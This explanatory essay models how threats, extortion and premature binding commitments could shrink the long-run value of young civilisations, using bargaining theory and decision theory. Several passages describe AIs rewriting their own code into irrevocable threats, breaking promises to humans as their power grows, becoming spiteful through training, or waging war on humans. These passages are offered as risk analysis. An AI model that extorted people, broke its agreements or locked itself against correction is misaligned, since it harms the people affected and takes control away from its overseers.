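# How much threats and premature commitments could take from a young civilisation's long-run value

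## What does it mean to discount a civilisation's future for threats?

A threat discount is the share of a civilisation's expected long-run value that one should subtract for extortion, carried-out threats and bad commitments. The idea applies to civilisations whose technology lets them settle other star systems and bind themselves to agreements for a very long time. It belongs to the study of the long-term future, where philosophers and AI researchers compare outcomes of vastly different scale. Most of its concepts come from bargaining theory.

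Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could bargain their way to a very good future, describes two powerful agents, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a great deal about animal welfare, and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If Bob gives in, he loses the resources. If he refuses and Alice follows through, the animals suffer and Alice has used some of her own resources on an outcome she never wanted. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

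### Threats, offers and commitments

A *threat*, as used here, is a conditional promise to harm another agent unless that agent gives something up, where carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) similarly defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the moment came. If one would want to do it anyway, he called the declaration a *warning*. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, which he would rather not do, he is making a threat. Alice's announcement is a threat because she gains nothing from mistreating animals. If she had been planning to do it for profit, the harm would still be real, but it would belong in an estimate of how badly people like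 Alice use their resources, not in the threat discount.

To work, a threat must also include a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. Bob has no reason to pay if Alice will mistreat the animals regardless. Schelling made the same point about nuclear deterrence, where a threat of massive destruction works only with an implied assurance that an adversary who complies will survive.

An *offer* is a proposal to make someone better off if they comply, while a threat is a proposal to make them worse off if they don't. Telling the two apart requires a baseline for "better" and "worse". *Coercion*, Kiener's encyclopedia entry on the philosophical debate, traces the difficulty of choosing one to an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer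 compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and other philosophers have objected to that choice ever since.

The same ambiguity would arise in bargaining between civilisations. Suppose Alice already keeps animals in bad conditions because it is cheap, and Bob pays her to stop. Most people would call that trade, and Forethought counts such deals among the main reasons for optimism about the future. Suppose instead that she began keeping them only because she had heard that Bob would pay. The two transactions can look identical from outside. Schelling's criterion distinguishes them by what Alice would have done if Bob had never been willing to pay, but Bob may have no way of finding that out.

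Bob may not believe Alice, so she needs a *commitment*, a binding restriction on her own future choices that others can observe or predict. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has improved his position by limiting his own options. His commitment is unconditional because it binds him whatever the seller does. A threat rests on a conditional commitment, which fixes how the threatener will respond to each thing the other side might do.

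If Bob gives in, that is *capitulation*, and resources pass to the threatener. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, it becomes an *executed threat*. Philosophers who write about coercion often leave executed threats aside because, as Kiener reports, most of them hold that coercion occurs only if the victim complies. But a refused threat can reduce a future's value more than capitulation does.

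### Where the value goes

Giving in to a threat transfers resources, so the loss depends on what the new owner does with them. If Bob hands Alice a galaxy that she would use half as well, by the evaluator's standards, half its value is lost. The worry is that resources could flow systematically to agents who use them badly. Forethought thinks this is possible because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of what they own to extortion, even if nobody carried out a threat. Each transfer also gives the extortioner more resources with which to threaten the next target.

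The harm from executed threats is a separate problem from the loss of resources through extortion. Tobias Baumann proposes a way to make executed threats harmless in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering. He acknowledges that his proposal would not stop extortion from taking resources. The harm from an executed threat depends on the *badness ratio*, which is how bad the worst use of a unit of resources is, divided by how good the best use is. At a ratio of ten, each unit that Alice spends on the worst use cancels ten units that Bob spends on the best use.

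Baumann calls threats negative-sum. In a transfer alone, one side's gain might roughly match the other's loss, but carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, and so does the work of making it credible. A civilisation that expected to threaten others about as often as they threatened it could therefore still expect a net loss.

Defending against threats also sacrifices some value. Schelling suggested, while admitting that it was perhaps impractical, that a law could discourage kidnapping by immediately confining the victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to collect a ransom from. Such a law might work, but innocent people would lose their liberty. A civilisation that refused to receive messages from strangers would likewise escape some threats but lose any trade those strangers might have brought. It could try to screen out only the threats, but Baumann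 expects that they will be quite hard to tell apart from mutually beneficial trade. Forethought still recommends trying hard to prevent destructive threats even where prevention itself sacrifices value, so part of the discount will remain even if the defences succeed completely.

Bad commitments can destroy value without any threat. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely, and in which people bargain by post. The buyer signs a letter binding himself to pay no more than $16,000. Before it arrives, the seller signs one binding himself to accept no less than $19,000. Both would have preferred a sale at either price to no sale, but their commitments now rule one out. Similarly, after a threat has failed, both sides would like to cancel the commitment behind it, but different ways of cancelling favour different sides, and Schelling thought that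 they might be unable to cooperate on cancelling it.

Human commitments usually leave some way out, because officials retire, courts set contracts aside, and people lose interest. Forethought expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make iron-clad contracts possible. It counts this in favour of trade, since parties who don't trust each other could still make deals. But such contracts would also make foolish commitments permanent, and the danger grows if agents feel pressure to bind themselves quickly. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this pressure in a commitment race, where each agent gains by committing before the others do, so all commit too early.

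### A one-off discount

Nobody knows how a civilisation's future will go, so the quantity to adjust is an expected value. One lists the possible futures, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Write V₀ for the expected long-run value of a civilisation in a world without threats or bad commitments, and V₁ for its expected value once they are taken into account. The threat discount d is the proportional difference:

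d = (V₀ − V₁) / V₀, or equivalently V₁ = (1 − d) × V₀

As an invented example, suppose a civilisation controls 100 units of resources, each worth 1 when well used, and uses 2 of them on defence whatever happens. With probability 0.80 nobody threatens it, and its future is worth 98. With probability 0.15 it capitulates and hands over 30 units to an agent who wastes them, which leaves 68. With probability 0.05 it refuses, and the threatener uses 5 units to do harm at a badness ratio of ten, which leaves 48. The expected value is 91, so the discount is 9 percent: 2 points from defence, 4.5 from capitulation and 2.5 from threats carried out. These losses are linked, because a civilisation that resolved never to capitulate would avoid the 4.5-point loss but might have more threats carried out against it.

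For most purposes, one can treat the discount as a multiplier, here 0.91. This works well when a civilisation loses a share of its resources, since it cannot hand over more than it has. But the harm from executed threats has no such limit. If the badness ratio in the example were a hundred, the same 5 units of harm would subtract 500 from a future worth 98, and it would have been better if that civilisation had never existed. Forethought says that threats could make some futures worse than extinction. In such cases, it is safer to subtract the loss than to use a multiplier, and d can then exceed 100 percent.

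A threat discount of 9 percent takes 9 percent off all future value, whether it arrives next century or in a million years. This differs from the discount rates that economists apply to future costs and benefits, which compound each year. At 1 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and a benefit a thousand years away for about 0.004 percent. People defend such rates by appeal to pure time preference, which is caring less about things because they come later, or to a steady yearly chance of catastrophe.

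Treating the discount as one-off assumes that most of the danger falls within a limited period, after which agents have made their bargains and commitments and the results persist. If every future century brought a new, independent chance of permanent loss, the losses would compound, and a discount rate would be appropriate instead.

Discounting all surviving civilisations equally would leave their ranking unchanged but reduce the gain from surviving. If the discount were larger for some futures than for others, it could change which future is most worth working towards.

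### Young civilisations and AI-run civilisations

A *young civilisation* has powerful technology but has not yet expanded into space or settled how to reason about commitments. "Young" refers to a stage of development, so a species with a million years of history would count as young in the decade after it built its first superintelligent machines. Humanity might enter this stage by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Kokotajlo suggests that building AGI and letting it modify itself may be one of the occasions when hasty commitments end in disaster.

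An *AI-run civilisation* is one controlled by AIs whose values their makers did not intend. It is compared with a civilisation whose AIs are aligned with human values. The label refers to whose values govern, since machines might do nearly all the work in both. Either kind of civilisation could be young.

An AI-run civilisation might be worth little by human standards even if nobody ever threatened it, because its AIs wanted worthless things. That shortfall belongs in V₀. The threat discount covers only the further value lost to threats and bad commitments. Confusing the two makes it easy to count the same pessimism twice.

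### Three ways to decide whether to pay

Whether Bob should give in depends partly on how he ought to reason, and decision theorists disagree about that. Suppose Bob owns 100 units. Alice has studied him closely enough to predict his behaviour almost without error, and she sends a threat only when she expects him to give in. When she does, she demands 30 units and threatens harm that is as bad for Bob as losing 60. Bob has received a sealed envelope from her that contains either a threat or a blank sheet. Before opening it, he must decide whether to give in if it contains a threat.

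*Causal decision theory* is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Alice sealed the envelope yesterday, so nothing Bob does today can change its contents. If it contains a threat, paying leaves him 30 units better off than refusing, and otherwise his answer makes no difference. A causal reasoner therefore pays, and Alice predicted this, so she sent a threat. The same reasoner would gladly have committed to refusing before Alice began studying him, because a commitment then would have affected what she did.

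According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Since Alice predicts so well, a decision to refuse is strong evidence that the sheet is blank. Bob therefore expects to keep about 100 units if he refuses and about 70 if he pays, so he decides to refuse. But if he then opens the envelope and finds a threat, refusing can no longer be evidence that the sheet is blank, so he changes his mind and pays. If Alice foresees this, she will send the threat.

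An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* chooses a whole policy, which Baumann describes as a mapping from inputs to actions. It picks the policy that does best from an earlier standpoint and follows it whatever it learns later. Before Alice has sent anything, Bob can expect about 100 units from the rule "always refuse" and about 70 from the rule "pay when a threat comes". So he decides to refuse before he opens the envelope, and he still refuses after reading the threat. When Alice mispredicts, he loses 60. The advantage of refusing also depends on Alice choosing her targets by predicting how they will respond. Against someone who threatens everybody, always refusing would do worse than paying.

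A threat can be made without the envelope. Suppose Alice and Bob live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Each can still infer that someone like the other probably exists, or simulate such an agent, and work out what it would do. Alice could then adopt the rule of mistreating animals in her own region unless she predicts that Bob, in his, is devoting some of his resources to what she likes. This kind of influence, between agents that never communicate but reason about or simulate each other, is called *acausal*. A causal reasoner in Bob's place would ignore Alice, since nothing he does can affect her. For an evidential or updateless reasoner, whether to give in is still an open question.

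## Why would a rational agent make a threat and carry it out?

Suppose that Alice demands resources worth 10 from Bob and threatens to harm him if he refuses. The harm would be as bad for him as losing 40, and Alice would lose 2 by inflicting it. Once Bob has refused, the harm can no longer change his mind, so Alice would gain nothing from carrying out the threat. A rational Alice would drop the matter. Bob can foresee this and refuse, and Alice can foresee his refusal and not threaten him. If all agents reasoned like this, threats would destroy no value.

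Carrying out a threat by definition leaves the threatener worse off, so we need to explain how someone ends up doing what they would rather not do.

### Making a threat believable

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, studied a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept the result. Because punishing also hurts the threatener, her threat starts out somewhat implausible, and Ellsberg described four ways to make it plausible enough. She can bind herself irrevocably. She can put up a forfeit, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. If Alice deposits 3 units with someone who will keep them unless she punishes Bob, she loses 2 by punishing him and 3 by letting him off. She can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her. Finally, she can appear irrational or actually be irrational,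 as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

None of these has to convince Bob completely. If he thinks Alice will follow through with probability r, he expects to lose 40r by refusing and 10 by yielding, so he does better to yield once r is above 10/40, or 25 percent. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*, the highest chance of punishment at which resisting is no worse for the victim than complying. In this simple case, it equals the loss from complying divided by the threatened loss.

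Worse threats therefore need less credibility. If Alice could threaten Bob with a loss of 4,000 instead of 40, his critical risk would fall to 0.25 percent, and he would have reason to give in even if he were 99 percent sure she was bluffing. An agent capable of enormous harm could thus extort small concessions with threats that hardly anyone believed. This advantage shrinks if Alice would also lose more by carrying out a worse threat, because Bob would then have more reason to think she was bluffing.

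Alice might also carry out a threat to maintain her reputation. If one future target gives in, she gains 10 units, as much as she loses by carrying out five threats. But this works only if later targets hear what happened to earlier ones and expect the same treatment, so it would not help an agent that planned to make one very large demand and then stop.

In humans, anger can make a threat credible, as a commitment would. The game theory paper *Credible Threats* (2025) considers a player who threatens to punish another if he makes a certain move. If he believes her, and she believes that he does, she will be more frustrated if he makes the move anyway than if she had said nothing. She may then prefer punishing him to sharing with him. If so, her threat has become what Schelling called a warning, because she now wants to carry it out. Whether AIs would have anything like this temperament depends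 on how people build and train them.

### How much a committed threatener destroys

Suppose Alice has bound herself to punish every refusal, and she threatens many targets like Bob. She gains 10 from each target who yields and loses 2 on each who refuses. If a share y of them yield, her average gain per threat is 10y − 2(1 − y). This is positive when y is more than 1/6, so she gains on average even if four out of five targets refuse.

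If half of her targets yield, she carries out half her threats and gains 4 units per threat on average. Her targets lose 25 units on average, because those who yield lose 10 and those who refuse lose 40. Each threat therefore causes an average net loss of 21 units. The table shows how these averages change with the share of targets who yield.

| Share of targets who yield | Alice's average gain | Targets' average loss | Value destroyed |
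|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −0.8 | 37 | 37.8 |
| 1 in 6 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 25 | 21 |
| 9 in 10 | 8.8 | 13 | 4.2 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Among threats worth making, those that barely benefit Alice destroy the most. She ignores the 40 units that someone else loses with each refusal, so she will keep threatening until her own small losses outweigh what she takes. In the last column, a unit is equally valuable whoever holds it. For someone who shares Bob's values and thinks Alice would waste whatever she took, the targets' losses are a better measure, and these are still 10 per threat when everyone gives in.

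Bluffing can explain why targets refuse, which the table does not. A target who knew that Alice had committed herself would face a 100 percent risk of punishment if he refused, so he would pay. Suppose instead that only one threatener in five has made a commitment and the rest are bluffing. Targets who cannot tell them apart face a 20 percent risk, which is below the critical 25 percent, so they all refuse. The bluffers lose nothing, while the committed threateners each spend 2 units to do 40 units of harm. Every target chose correctly given what he knew. The committed threateners would have done better not to commit, but they had to decide before they knew how many bluffers there would be.

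### Fearon's explanations of war

Fearon (1995) asked a similar question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Since war is costly, why don't rational governments agree beforehand on a settlement that both would prefer to fighting? In one of his examples, two states bargain over $100. Either can instead start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 on average to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

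More generally, suppose that state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and that their losses from fighting would be worth shares a and b of the prize, respectively. If neither likes gambling for its own sake and the prize is divisible, any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both than war. This range exists because fighting causes losses.

In Alice's case, the room for agreement is wider still. After a refusal, Bob would give up as many as 40 units to avoid the harm, and Alice would give up as many as 2 to escape her own commitment, so a deal could save them 42 units in total. Alice's following through is even harder to explain than a war, because a state that fights may win the prize, while Alice cannot win it by carrying out her threat.

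One of the two explanations Fearon found convincing is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If each state in the example felt certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would agree about the odds, so each must know something that the other doesn't. They could still avoid war by sharing what they know, but a weak state gains by seeming strong, and a strong one may lose an advantage by revealing how it would fight. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and a historian whom Fearon cites suggests that deliberate Japanese secrecy may have been the reason. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, judged it more accurately. Agents who are committed to their threats have the same difficulty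 in proving it, because a bluffer can just as easily say "I really will do it".

The other explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Extortion is prone to this because the victim has to believe that paying will end the matter. If Bob expects Alice to demand another 10 later, he stands to lose 20 by yielding, and his critical risk rises from 25 to 50 percent. If he expects three more demands, he would lose as much by yielding as by being punished, so he has no reason to pay. Victims will therefore refuse more often when an extortioner cannot credibly promise to stop.

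Fearon also considered indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, as an explanation for war, but found it less compelling. States can usually offer money or concessions on another issue, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, but Fearon attributes the difficulty of dividing the throne to the conventions of the time rather than to anything inherent in the stakes.

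### How often threats between states succeed

The political scientist Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) describes a dataset of 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the data in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) to test whether nuclear weapons make such threats more effective. About a third of the threats by states without nuclear weapons succeeded, compared with about a fifth of those by nuclear states. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped.

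They argued that nuclear weapons are bad at seizing the things that states demand, and that using them would greatly harm the user's own interests. This fits the earlier point about credibility, that making the harm greater lowers the critical risk but may lower the target's estimate of r even more. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser asked why threats so often fail even though states usually direct them at much weaker opponents. He argued that a target worries that yielding would invite further demands, and that powerful challengers underestimate this worry.

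Both success rates are above the 1 in 6 at which Alice breaks even, so she would gain on average by making threats if hers succeeded as often. But the figures are weak evidence of how often her targets would yield, because states choose whom to threaten, and governments that give way before anyone threatens them go unrecorded. We also can't infer how often threats were carried out from how often they failed, since some states were bluffing and backed down when their targets refused. The finding most likely to carry over seems to be that threats often fail even when the threatener is much stronger. However, none of these governments could inspect another's intentions directly, and advanced AIs might be able to.

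### Humans and AIs that cannot read each other

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs with different goals and roughly equal power. It leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict and would have little reason to bargain.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, there has never been such a war to learn from, and humans may be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools. He adds that the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. By Fearon's strict standard, that kind of disagreement is a failure of reasoning and not a rational cause of war, so it should matter less as both sides become more capable.

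Goldstein also expects a severe commitment problem, because AIs may rapidly become more powerful. As an invented example, suppose that humans and AIs have 100 units to divide now and another 100 later, and that a war now would settle both divisions and destroy a fifth of everything. Humans would have an 80 percent chance of winning now but only 5 percent later. Fighting now is worth 128 units to them, which is 80 percent of the remaining 160. Peace would give them at most 104, because they could get no more than 100 now, and later the AIs would need to offer them only the 4 units that a late war would be worth to them. If the AIs promised humans 65 units in each period, humans would get 130 and the AIs 70. Both would prefer this to war, which is worth 32 to the AIs, but later the AIs would have no reason to keep the promise. Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein points out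 that if humans and AIs argued over whether the AIs could improve themselves, even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would make the AIs stronger in the next negotiation.

A conflict between humans and AIs might also be harder to limit once it had begun. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because each had cities to lose, but AIs may have no cities or civilians. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Without familiar limits to rely on, both sides may be less confident than that, and carrying out a threat could then do much more harm than either intended.

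### AIs that can inspect each other's code

The prospects look different for AIs that can examine one another. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks which causes of conflict would remain among very capable AIs. The essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, on how far research could prevent such conflict.

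Private information would cause much less trouble. Two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the AIs need to reach a bargain, so that neither gives away its weaknesses. Sometimes it is enough that agents are able to disclose their strength. The strongest do so to make others back down, the next strongest follow to avoid looking weak, and soon everyone assumes that an agent that reveals nothing is weak. In the example with the bluffers, the committed threateners would show their code, and targets would ignore anyone who didn't.

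But targets would then know which threats were real, and those who were still free to choose would pay. Inspection would move the committed threateners from the top of the table to its last row, where they carry out no threats and collect 10 units from everyone. Better disclosure can therefore reduce the harm from threats that are carried out while increasing the losses from giving in. Disclosure may also be incomplete. Clifton suggests that in a very complex civilisation, willingness to fight might depend on so many things that others could discover it only by running simulations that use a lot of resources.

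Clifton's remedy for commitment problems is for two AIs to build a successor together whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The humans and AIs in the earlier example could then agree to the split of 65 units per period, because the AIs could no longer break their word later. Binding agreements also resolve most disputes over stakes that can't be divided. Two sides that both want a holy site could draw lots for it, but Clifton notes that the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to. If no lottery is possible and neither side would accept anything in place of the site, Clifton argues that fighting over it is not a failure of bargaining, because no available outcome would suit both sides better.

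These solutions assume the AIs dislike conflict. A spiteful agent values another's losses, so it loses less by carrying out a threat. If Alice valued Bob's losses at one-fortieth of their size, his loss of 40 would be worth 1 to her. Her net loss from punishing him would fall from 2 to 1, and she could gain on average even if only about 1 target in 11 yielded. At one-twentieth, she would lose nothing by punishing him. Clifton thinks training could produce such preferences by accident, for instance by rewarding AIs for beating their opponents instead of for doing well.

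Partly improving agents' ability to make commitments could also be worse than not improving it at all. Clifton reports that unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk found cases in which more credible commitments led agents to threaten more often and increased the total loss. The Alice example shows how this could happen. If she cannot bind herself, she makes no threats and destroys nothing. If she can bind herself but only half her targets believe it, she destroys 21 units per threat. If everyone can verify her commitment and nobody has made a rival one, she again destroys nothing, though she takes 10 units from each target.

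Rival commitments are the cause of conflict that Clifton expects to remain even if agents can inspect each other perfectly and make perfectly binding promises. Fearon assumed that states would settle on a mutually beneficial bargain when one was available. Clifton drops this assumption because rational agents may have to commit themselves before they know what others have committed to. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to bind herself to punish refusals, while Bob is deciding whether to bind himself to refuse all threats. Alice gains nothing if she stays uncommitted, so binding herself is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that Bob is already bound is less than 5 in 6. Bob can expect to lose 10 units to her sooner or later if he stays uncommitted, so binding himself is worthwhile if he thinks the chance that she is already bound is less than 1 in 4. Both can reasonably hold these beliefs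 and commit on the same day. When they then inspect each other's code, they learn that Alice will carry out the threat and that together they will lose 42 units, but neither can prevent it.

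## What is a commitment race, and can it be stopped?

Alice and Bob could have avoided their conflict if either had checked what the other was doing before committing, but each agent in a commitment race has a reason not to check.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo makes the argument about agents he calls *consequentialists*, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They ignore how their options came about, so it makes no difference to them if someone created a bad situation in order to exploit them. The argument has roughly five steps:

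1. When a consequentialist learns of a credible commitment, it gives way, because that is by then its best remaining option.
2. A consequentialist that commits first can therefore take most of whatever it and another are dividing.
3. One that learns about the other side before committing may discover a commitment and yield to it. It would have done better not to learn.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it knows little about the others.
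5. Agents that commit without knowing about each other may make incompatible commitments, and if these are truly binding, neither side can withdraw.

Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Most people are not like this, and even a consequentialist may refuse a bully to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo grants that reputation usually matters more than the immediate stakes, as with a child who won't hand over lunch money because the bully would come back for more. He doubts that concern for reputation would restrain powerful AIs as effectively, partly because their threats could be so devastating.

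Agents can clash without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet and end up at war.

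The two standards can produce different splits. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 units to divide, and Alice has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, because that split has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 3.75 and Bob 6.25, because 3.75 is the same fraction of 6 as 6.25 is of 10. If Alice has committed to the first standard and Bob to the second, they demand a total of 11.25 units, and each sees the other as a bully.

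Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early would stop even capable AIs from thinking for long enough to foresee such a disaster and choose better commitments. They would weigh that pressure against the benefits of learning more, but would still commit sooner than was good for them as a group. One objection is that an agent that fell for "commit now, before it's too late" would fall for many similar bad arguments, and so be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it.

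He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. But he thinks an AI with good values could do so badly in fights with other value systems that we would wish we had built one that wanted only paperclips. Presumably this is because its enemies would punish it by harming the things we care about.

### Ten units to divide

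A small example shows how a race can destroy value. Alice and Bob again have 10 units to divide, and this time each can use all of them. Each can either stay moderate or commit to taking 8. The table gives Alice's share first, then Bob's.

| | Bob stays moderate | Bob commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays moderate** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Alice commits** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

A moderate agent accepts 2 when the other agent has committed, because the alternative is nothing. If both commit, they never reach an agreement. Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first will win, but if both do it at once, they crash.

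By committing, Alice gains 3 units if Bob is moderate and loses 2 if he has committed, so committing is worthwhile if she thinks he is less than 60 percent likely to commit. Bob faces the same choice. An arrangement where one always commits and the other always yields would be stable, but nothing in the game determines who gets which role. If they cannot settle this, they may end up in the *mixed equilibrium*, where each commits 60 percent of the time and neither can do better by changing alone. Both then commit 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Since each clash destroys everything, they lose 36 percent of the value on average. Each gets an average of 3.2 units, compared with 5 if neither could commit.

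If a clash also starts a war, each side ends up with −10 instead of 0. Committing against a committed opponent then leaves a side 12 units worse off than not committing, so committing is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a committed opponent is below 20 percent. In the new mixed equilibrium, each side commits 20 percent of the time, and they clash 4 percent of the time. In a clash, the two sides lose 30 units in total, the 10 they could have shared plus 20 of harm from the war. The average loss is 1.2 units, or 12 percent.

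Worse clashes thus do less damage on average, because agents try harder to avoid them. If each side ended at −100, the average loss would be less than 2 percent. This is reassuring only if we can rely on agents to judge each other correctly. Suppose that, in the version with the war, each thinks the other is only 10 percent likely to commit. Both will then commit for certain and destroy 30 units, three times as much as they had to divide. If one pair in twenty made this mistake, the average loss would more than double, from 1.2 units to about 2.6. Worse clashes deter agents who estimate the risk well but increase the harm done by those who don't, and agents in a race have little information for estimating it.

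The example also assumes the two are equally fast. If Alice is visibly faster, she commits, Bob sees this, and she gets 8 units while he gets 2. No units are destroyed, though someone who thinks Alice will waste hers would still count a loss. A difference in speed helps only if both know about it, because if each believes they are faster, both commit. They could do better by tossing a coin to decide who may commit, which would prevent clashes and give each 5 units on average. But they would have to agree to this before either committed.

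Finally, the example assumes that a committer always takes 8 units. If a committer took only 6, and a clash still left both sides with nothing, each would commit 20 percent of the time and they would lose 4 percent of the total on average. If a committer took all 10, the other side would lose nothing by committing too, so both could commit every time and end up with nothing.

### What economists found

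Economists studied these problems long before anyone applied them to AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that if absolute commitments are freely available and each side knows the other's limits, each side tries to be the first to make a firm offer. He also noticed that ignorance can be an advantage. If everyone knows that a bargainer cannot receive messages, the other side cannot deter him from committing by announcing its own commitment, so it has to refrain from committing to avoid a stalemate. Kokotajlo's agents have a similar reason to avoid learning about each other.

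Many of the commitments Schelling described can be undone. For example, the seller can offer the third party in the house buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. If an AI committed itself by rewriting its own code, there might be nobody who could be paid to release it.

Later economists examined commitments that may or may not hold. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, as summarised in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), a bargainer's loss from backing down is private information. Bargainers in this model may fail to agree, and if a large loss is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure. This makes sense because a bargainer who can probably retreat risks little by making an aggressive demand, so both make one, and occasionally neither can retreat.

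The 10-unit example shows the same effect. Suppose that an attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, the agents learn whether it worked only afterwards, and a clash leaves both with nothing. An attempt is worthwhile as long as the other side is less than 60 percent likely to end up committed. So if q is below 0.6, both always try, and they clash with probability q². On average, they lose 1 percent of the value when q is 0.1 and 9 percent when it is 0.3. The loss reaches 36 percent when q is 0.6 and stays there for higher values, because the agents then try less often.

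Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a bleaker result. In their model, making a commitment slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff, and bargainers try to commit to taking everything. Someone who faces such a demand has almost nothing to lose by making one too, so the loss does not level off at 36 percent. If attempts succeed with a probability q below 1, their analysis leaves only one outcome, in which conflict occurs with probability q². At a success rate of 90 percent, that is 81 percent of the time. If attempts never fail, conflict is still possible, but so are outcomes in which one side takes everything without a fight.

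This fits the modelling that Clifton reported, in which more credible commitments sometimes increased the total loss. How long commitments last also matters. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments lapse at random times, after which negotiators can make new ones. Both sides start with incompatible demands, hold out until one commitment lapses, and then agree. They lose time but not the whole deal, and the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms become.

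With more than two parties, whether commitments can waste value depends on how many have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* covers groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any share below some minimum. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which value is lost. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, presumably because the group can leave out a member who demands too much. A group of civilisations might be closer to the unanimous case if any one of them could ruin a settlement that left it out.

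People seem to handle simultaneous commitments better than these models imply. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students divide €12 in pairs, with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. In one version, both players simultaneously and irrevocably committed to a minimum share. If the minimums totalled more than €12, one player got €2 and the other nothing. Over time, nearly all the players settled on a minimum of €5 or €6, and clashes between commitments almost disappeared. By the last round, pairs were about 26 percentage points more likely to agree than pairs in an ordinary game of take-it-or-leave-it offers.

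Commitments may therefore help people coordinate when there is an obvious fair split. But these students were dividing a known sum of money with a clear midpoint, and they had time to learn, with the chance of agreement rising by about two percentage points per round. Two AIs that bind themselves once and permanently would get no practice, and they may not see the same midpoint, as the example with the two standards of fairness shows.

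### Racing in thought

Kokotajlo notes that moving "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time. If Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Friday without having heard of it, neither has moved first in this sense. Bob might also live a thousand years after Alice and still move first. If Alice works out that someone like him will commit to taking 8 units, and she settles for 2, his commitment has shaped hers before he has made it.

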